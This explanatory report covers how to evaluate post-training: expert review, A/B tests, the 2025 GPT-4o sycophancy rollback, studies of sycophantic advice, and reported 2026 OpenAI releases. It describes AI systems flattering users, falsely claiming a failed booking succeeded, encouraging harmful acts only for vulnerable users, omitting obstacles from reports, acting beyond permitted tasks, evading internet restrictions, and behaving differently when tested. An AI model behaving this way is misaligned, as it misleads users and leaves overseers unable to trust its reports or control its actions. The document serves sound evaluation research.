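GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, applies expert review to other fields. According to OpenAI, experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Keeping the tasks private greatly reduces the risk that a model has memorized the answers. A reviewer who reads an entire report can also notice faults that no answer key covers, such as a total added correctly from the wrong year's prices.

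OpenAI describes expert review as resource-intensive. Reviewers can also disagree, and judging how strict they are requires a baseline, such as METR's human-written changes. A high grade for a finished model doesn't show what its post-training contributed.

### Expert review before and after training

In their coding study, Shibaev and colleagues compared models before and after a particular kind of training, but relied on automatic tests. METR used expert reviewers to judge code, but compared finished models that differ in both pre-training and post-training. A better study would give expert reviewers work from one model before and after a single change.

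Both versions would attempt the same new tasks, with the same tools and the same limit on time or computation. The tasks should include some of the kind used in training and some that are clearly different. The researchers should use the intended users' scaffold, since the scaffold changed the result so much in the Django experiment. They could also include the format-only and random-reward controls.

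The same expert should judge both versions' work on a task, so that a strict reviewer affects both equally. The reviews should be some time apart and in random order, with no sign of which version produced the work. METR used separate rounds in this way and found no evidence that seeing an issue again made maintainers stricter or more lenient. A second reviewer should judge part of the work, and the sample should include human work of known quality. Reviewers should record a yes or no, the reason for each rejection, and how long the work would take to fix. This makes it possible to detect when a model's work needs less correction, even if it is rarely acceptable without changes.

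Suppose training makes 18% of tasks newly acceptable and 8% newly unacceptable, a gain of 10 points. Researchers need about 196 tasks, or 392 reviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level. At 20 minutes per review, that is about 130 hours of work. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about four times as long. If automatic tests reject the worst attempts first, experts have fewer to read, but researchers should still send them a random sample of the rejected attempts in case the tests are wrong.

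The broadband company could run a smaller version with 200 recent enquiries, including some about a product launched after it collected its training data. A billing specialist would see one reply from each version of the model and decide whether to send it, edit it or write a new one. The company should mix in several dozen replies by its experienced agents. If the specialist would send only 80% of the agents' replies unchanged, a rate of 70% for the trained model is close to the human standard. But if the starting model also reaches 70%, the company has no evidence that its training helped.

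## What deployment shows that tests before release miss

Expert reviewers see only the tasks a team gives them. Once a company releases a model, people use it for purposes its testers did not plan for, come back to it over weeks, and act on what it tells them. The company can then collect evidence it could not have had earlier, but the easiest evidence to record is whether users liked a reply, and users can like a model more even when it serves them worse.

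### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI prepares such an update by testing many small training changes separately, combining them in one model, and evaluating that model. The April update included changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

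The combined model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that cover mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

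OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' impressions. It launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

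OpenAI can establish these events from its own records, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. The account gives no figures for the A/B test and describes no training runs that left out one change, which would be the obvious control.

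Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while a second reward, based on what users like, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the second reward has a weight of w and the main one 1 − w, the honest reply scores 1 − 0.5w and the flattering one 0.8 + 0.1w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. If three changes each add 0.15 to w, starting from zero, each will pass a test on its own, and so will any two together, but all three bring w to 0.45, and training then favours the flattering reply.

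*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) attributes the sycophancy partly to ordinary overoptimisation. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. Such a person, like a visitor to Chatbot Arena, knows best what the question meant but also has the most to gain from hearing that they are right.

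Lambert suggests that the withdrawn model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. We can't tell from OpenAI's account whether this is true. But OpenAI reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so evaluations designed for other uses could have been accurate and still missed the problem.

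OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its deployment process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, to try some models with volunteers first, and to announce small updates and their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

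### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they use, including things that nobody has measured. So if their behavior differs by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference.

Suppose the broadband company gives 10,000 customers the old support model and 10,000 the new one. Within a week, 20% of the first group and 18% of the second report the same fault again. With groups this large, the 2-point improvement is 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The company should assign each customer to one model, rather than assigning each conversation separately, because a customer who gets bad advice from one model may call back and reach the other.

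The result applies only to the behaviour OpenAI measured, which was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users in the test may have preferred the new GPT-4o, in which case the test measured their response correctly. OpenAI itself criticised the test for lacking signals that would have shown sycophancy in enough detail.

Clicks can misrepresent even what users like, because few people click. For example, out of 100 customers, 10 might be delighted with a reply and 40 mildly annoyed. If five of the delighted customers click thumbs-up and one of the annoyed customers clicks thumbs-down, five of the six clicks are positive, although four times as many customers were annoyed as delighted.

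Short tests miss harm that appears later. Suppose the old support model leaves 700 of 1,000 billing customers satisfied at the end of the conversation. The new model promises 50 of the 1,000 a refund the company does not offer. Forty of those 50 would otherwise have been dissatisfied, so 740 customers leave satisfied and the new model seems 4 percentage points better. When the next bill arrives without the refund, all 50 are angry, and the number of satisfied customers drops to 690. A company that ended its test after a week would have chosen the worse model.

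Small tests also miss rare harm. If a new version does serious harm to one user in 10,000, a test with 5,000 users has a 61% chance of including no such case. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a version with the same rate of harm would seriously harm 50,000 of them.

Some harm falls on people who don't use the model. If a model persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel with their sister, the sister is in neither group of the test. The company could learn how the quarrel affected her only by surveying people outside the test and asking them different questions.

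### Whether A/B tests select models that keep their users

Some critics of A/B testing worry less about single errors than about the cumulative effect of using the tests for every update. If a company keeps only the versions that bring users back, then over many updates it selects for whatever brings them back, even if nobody intends this. Greater helpfulness would bring users back, but so might flattery, a habit of ending each answer with another question, or a reluctance to admit ignorance when doing so might send the user to a competitor.

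Each A/B test selects only weakly, because it ends in a choice between two versions, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model in many small steps. But small biases add up if they are always in the same direction. Suppose that at every update a team picks whichever of two candidates keeps more users, and that user retention has a correlation of 0.3 with flattery. The better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so each choice raises flattery by an average of 0.56 × 0.3 = 0.17 standard deviations. After 20 updates, the increase is 3.4 times the standard deviation among candidates for one update. The increase will be smaller if the team first rejects candidates that do badly on a sycophancy test.

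Lambert doubts that companies design models to retain users. People who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him that they were not thinking about retention at all, and he considers the GPT-4o update an error in training and evaluation. He adds that longer use raises OpenAI's costs. If the trainers were candid, their accounts are good evidence of their intentions, but the argument about selection does not depend on intentions, and the people who matter for it are those who decide which version to launch.

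The GPT-4o case supports part of the argument, because users' approval in an A/B test helped a sycophantic version win. But it is only one decision, and OpenAI reversed it within days, partly because of feedback from the same users.

Companies could test the argument with their own records. For each version they accepted or rejected, they would measure how sycophantic it was and how well it helped users with tasks whose results someone can check. If the accepted versions were more sycophantic but no more helpful than the rejected ones, that would support the argument. If retention rose only in versions that solved more tasks, or had no relation to sycophancy, the argument would be much weaker.

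Outsiders can test the argument that A/B testing makes models more sycophantic only by running the same sycophancy test on successive public versions. A steady rise in sycophancy would fit the argument but wouldn't prove it, since training on human preferences could have the same effect without any A/B test.

### Advice that people like and that may not help them

The argument assumes that people prefer flattering answers even when these are bad for them. The largest study of this question cited here, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants.

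To find out how common such answers are, the researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. When users described a harmful action, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed it in 47% of cases. A language model classified the answers, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones.

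In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others talked to one set up not to. Afterwards, participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated effect of approving replies compared with disapproving ones.

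| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the reply | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, named source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the 95% intervals were −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair the relationship and 0.27 to 0.66 for the quality rating. Participants also trusted the approving model more. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

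In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought less of replies they believed came from an AI, but those replies influenced them just as much. A warmer or more neutral style didn't significantly change their judgments either.

A company that A/B tested these two models would choose the approving one whether it went by quality ratings or by users' willingness to return. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may therefore not be enough if people stay satisfied with a model that keeps telling them they are right.

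The experiments are weaker evidence that flattery leaves people worse off than they would have been without any advice. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies that made people more apologetic. Right after one session, the researchers measured what people intended to do, but they did not check later whether anyone apologised or whether apologising improved the relationship. In the live chat, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. Still, the study clearly shows that approving replies change people's judgment and get better ratings, which is enough to make ratings an unsafe measure of good advice.

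### Training directly on users' approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a model on user approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback.

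In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and gave good feedback if it encouraged them. Almost all of the model's answers were unproblematic at first, but harmful ones appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

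The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users respond like this, while the rest approved of sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable 2% from how they described themselves. It encouraged only them and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Averages hide this kind of harm. If the vulnerable 2% approve of 20% of replies before training and 90% after it, overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, so an A/B test would record the harm as a small improvement. Reading conversations can reveal the harm, but the company has to draw its sample from the sensitive topics. If the model gives these users harmful replies 90% of the time, 1.8% of therapy conversations are harmful, and a reader who checks 200 of them at random will almost certainly find some. But if only one conversation in 50 resembles therapy, a random sample of 200 from the whole service will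 contain no harmful ones 93% of the time.

Existing tests did not reliably detect the change. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same when all users gave exploitable feedback, and did not differ from the starting model's when only 2% did. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

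The simulated users are the weak point of the study. The researchers instructed them to reward harmful replies and described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the result also held without that description. The experiment shows what training will do if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. The study by Wen and colleagues provides some evidence from real people. It found that training a model on human approval made raters worse at noticing its errors.

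### A release that good results did not save

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little supervision that it had planned to release in October. This was the opposite of its decision about GPT-4o. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back.

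The model had also improved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes hard. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh a more persistent model against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A test that only counts finished tasks can't make this comparison. It would record a success if the broadband company's model couldn't fix a bill under the customer's current tariff and switched the customer to another one without asking.

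Users might not object to a false report either. A customer who reads that the bill is now correct has no reason to click thumbs-down, just as the simulated users could not see that their booking had failed. To catch a false report, the company has to compare the model's report with the record of its actions.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra depended on more than test results. It came days after OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had evaded its internet restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also mentions a coming Senate hearing and a lawsuit that sought to stop new releases without outside safety checks. These reports contain no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have released it without these other events. OpenAI did release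 other models in the series, and its *Research* page lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then the company had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report for the release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's overall finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

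OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting, and this fault was still present to some degree in its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. The card compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved on the shelved version. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi concludes that similar scores now mean worse behaviour, because the tests have become less trustworthy. The scores alone can't establish this, but records from real use matter more if a model behaves better when it detects a test.

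GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI now listens to testers' doubts, because the warning in 2026 was a set of measured failures. In 2025 it was an impression that a few people had trouble putting into words. Lambert thinks that trusting measurements over gut feelings is central to how researchers and engineers work. A better test of OpenAI's promise would be a model that scored well throughout but that its expert testers still disliked.

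The broadband company can make such decisions easier by deciding before the trial which findings will stop a release. One invented refund in 300 billing replies might be enough to stop it. If a specialist finds none, the true rate is probably below 1%, but at 20,000 replies a month that could still mean up to 200 false promises. The specialist therefore needs to keep reading a sample after release, including replies that customers liked. The company should also leave a few thousand customers on the old model for three months, long enough for several bills to arrive, and be ready to switch everyone back to it.
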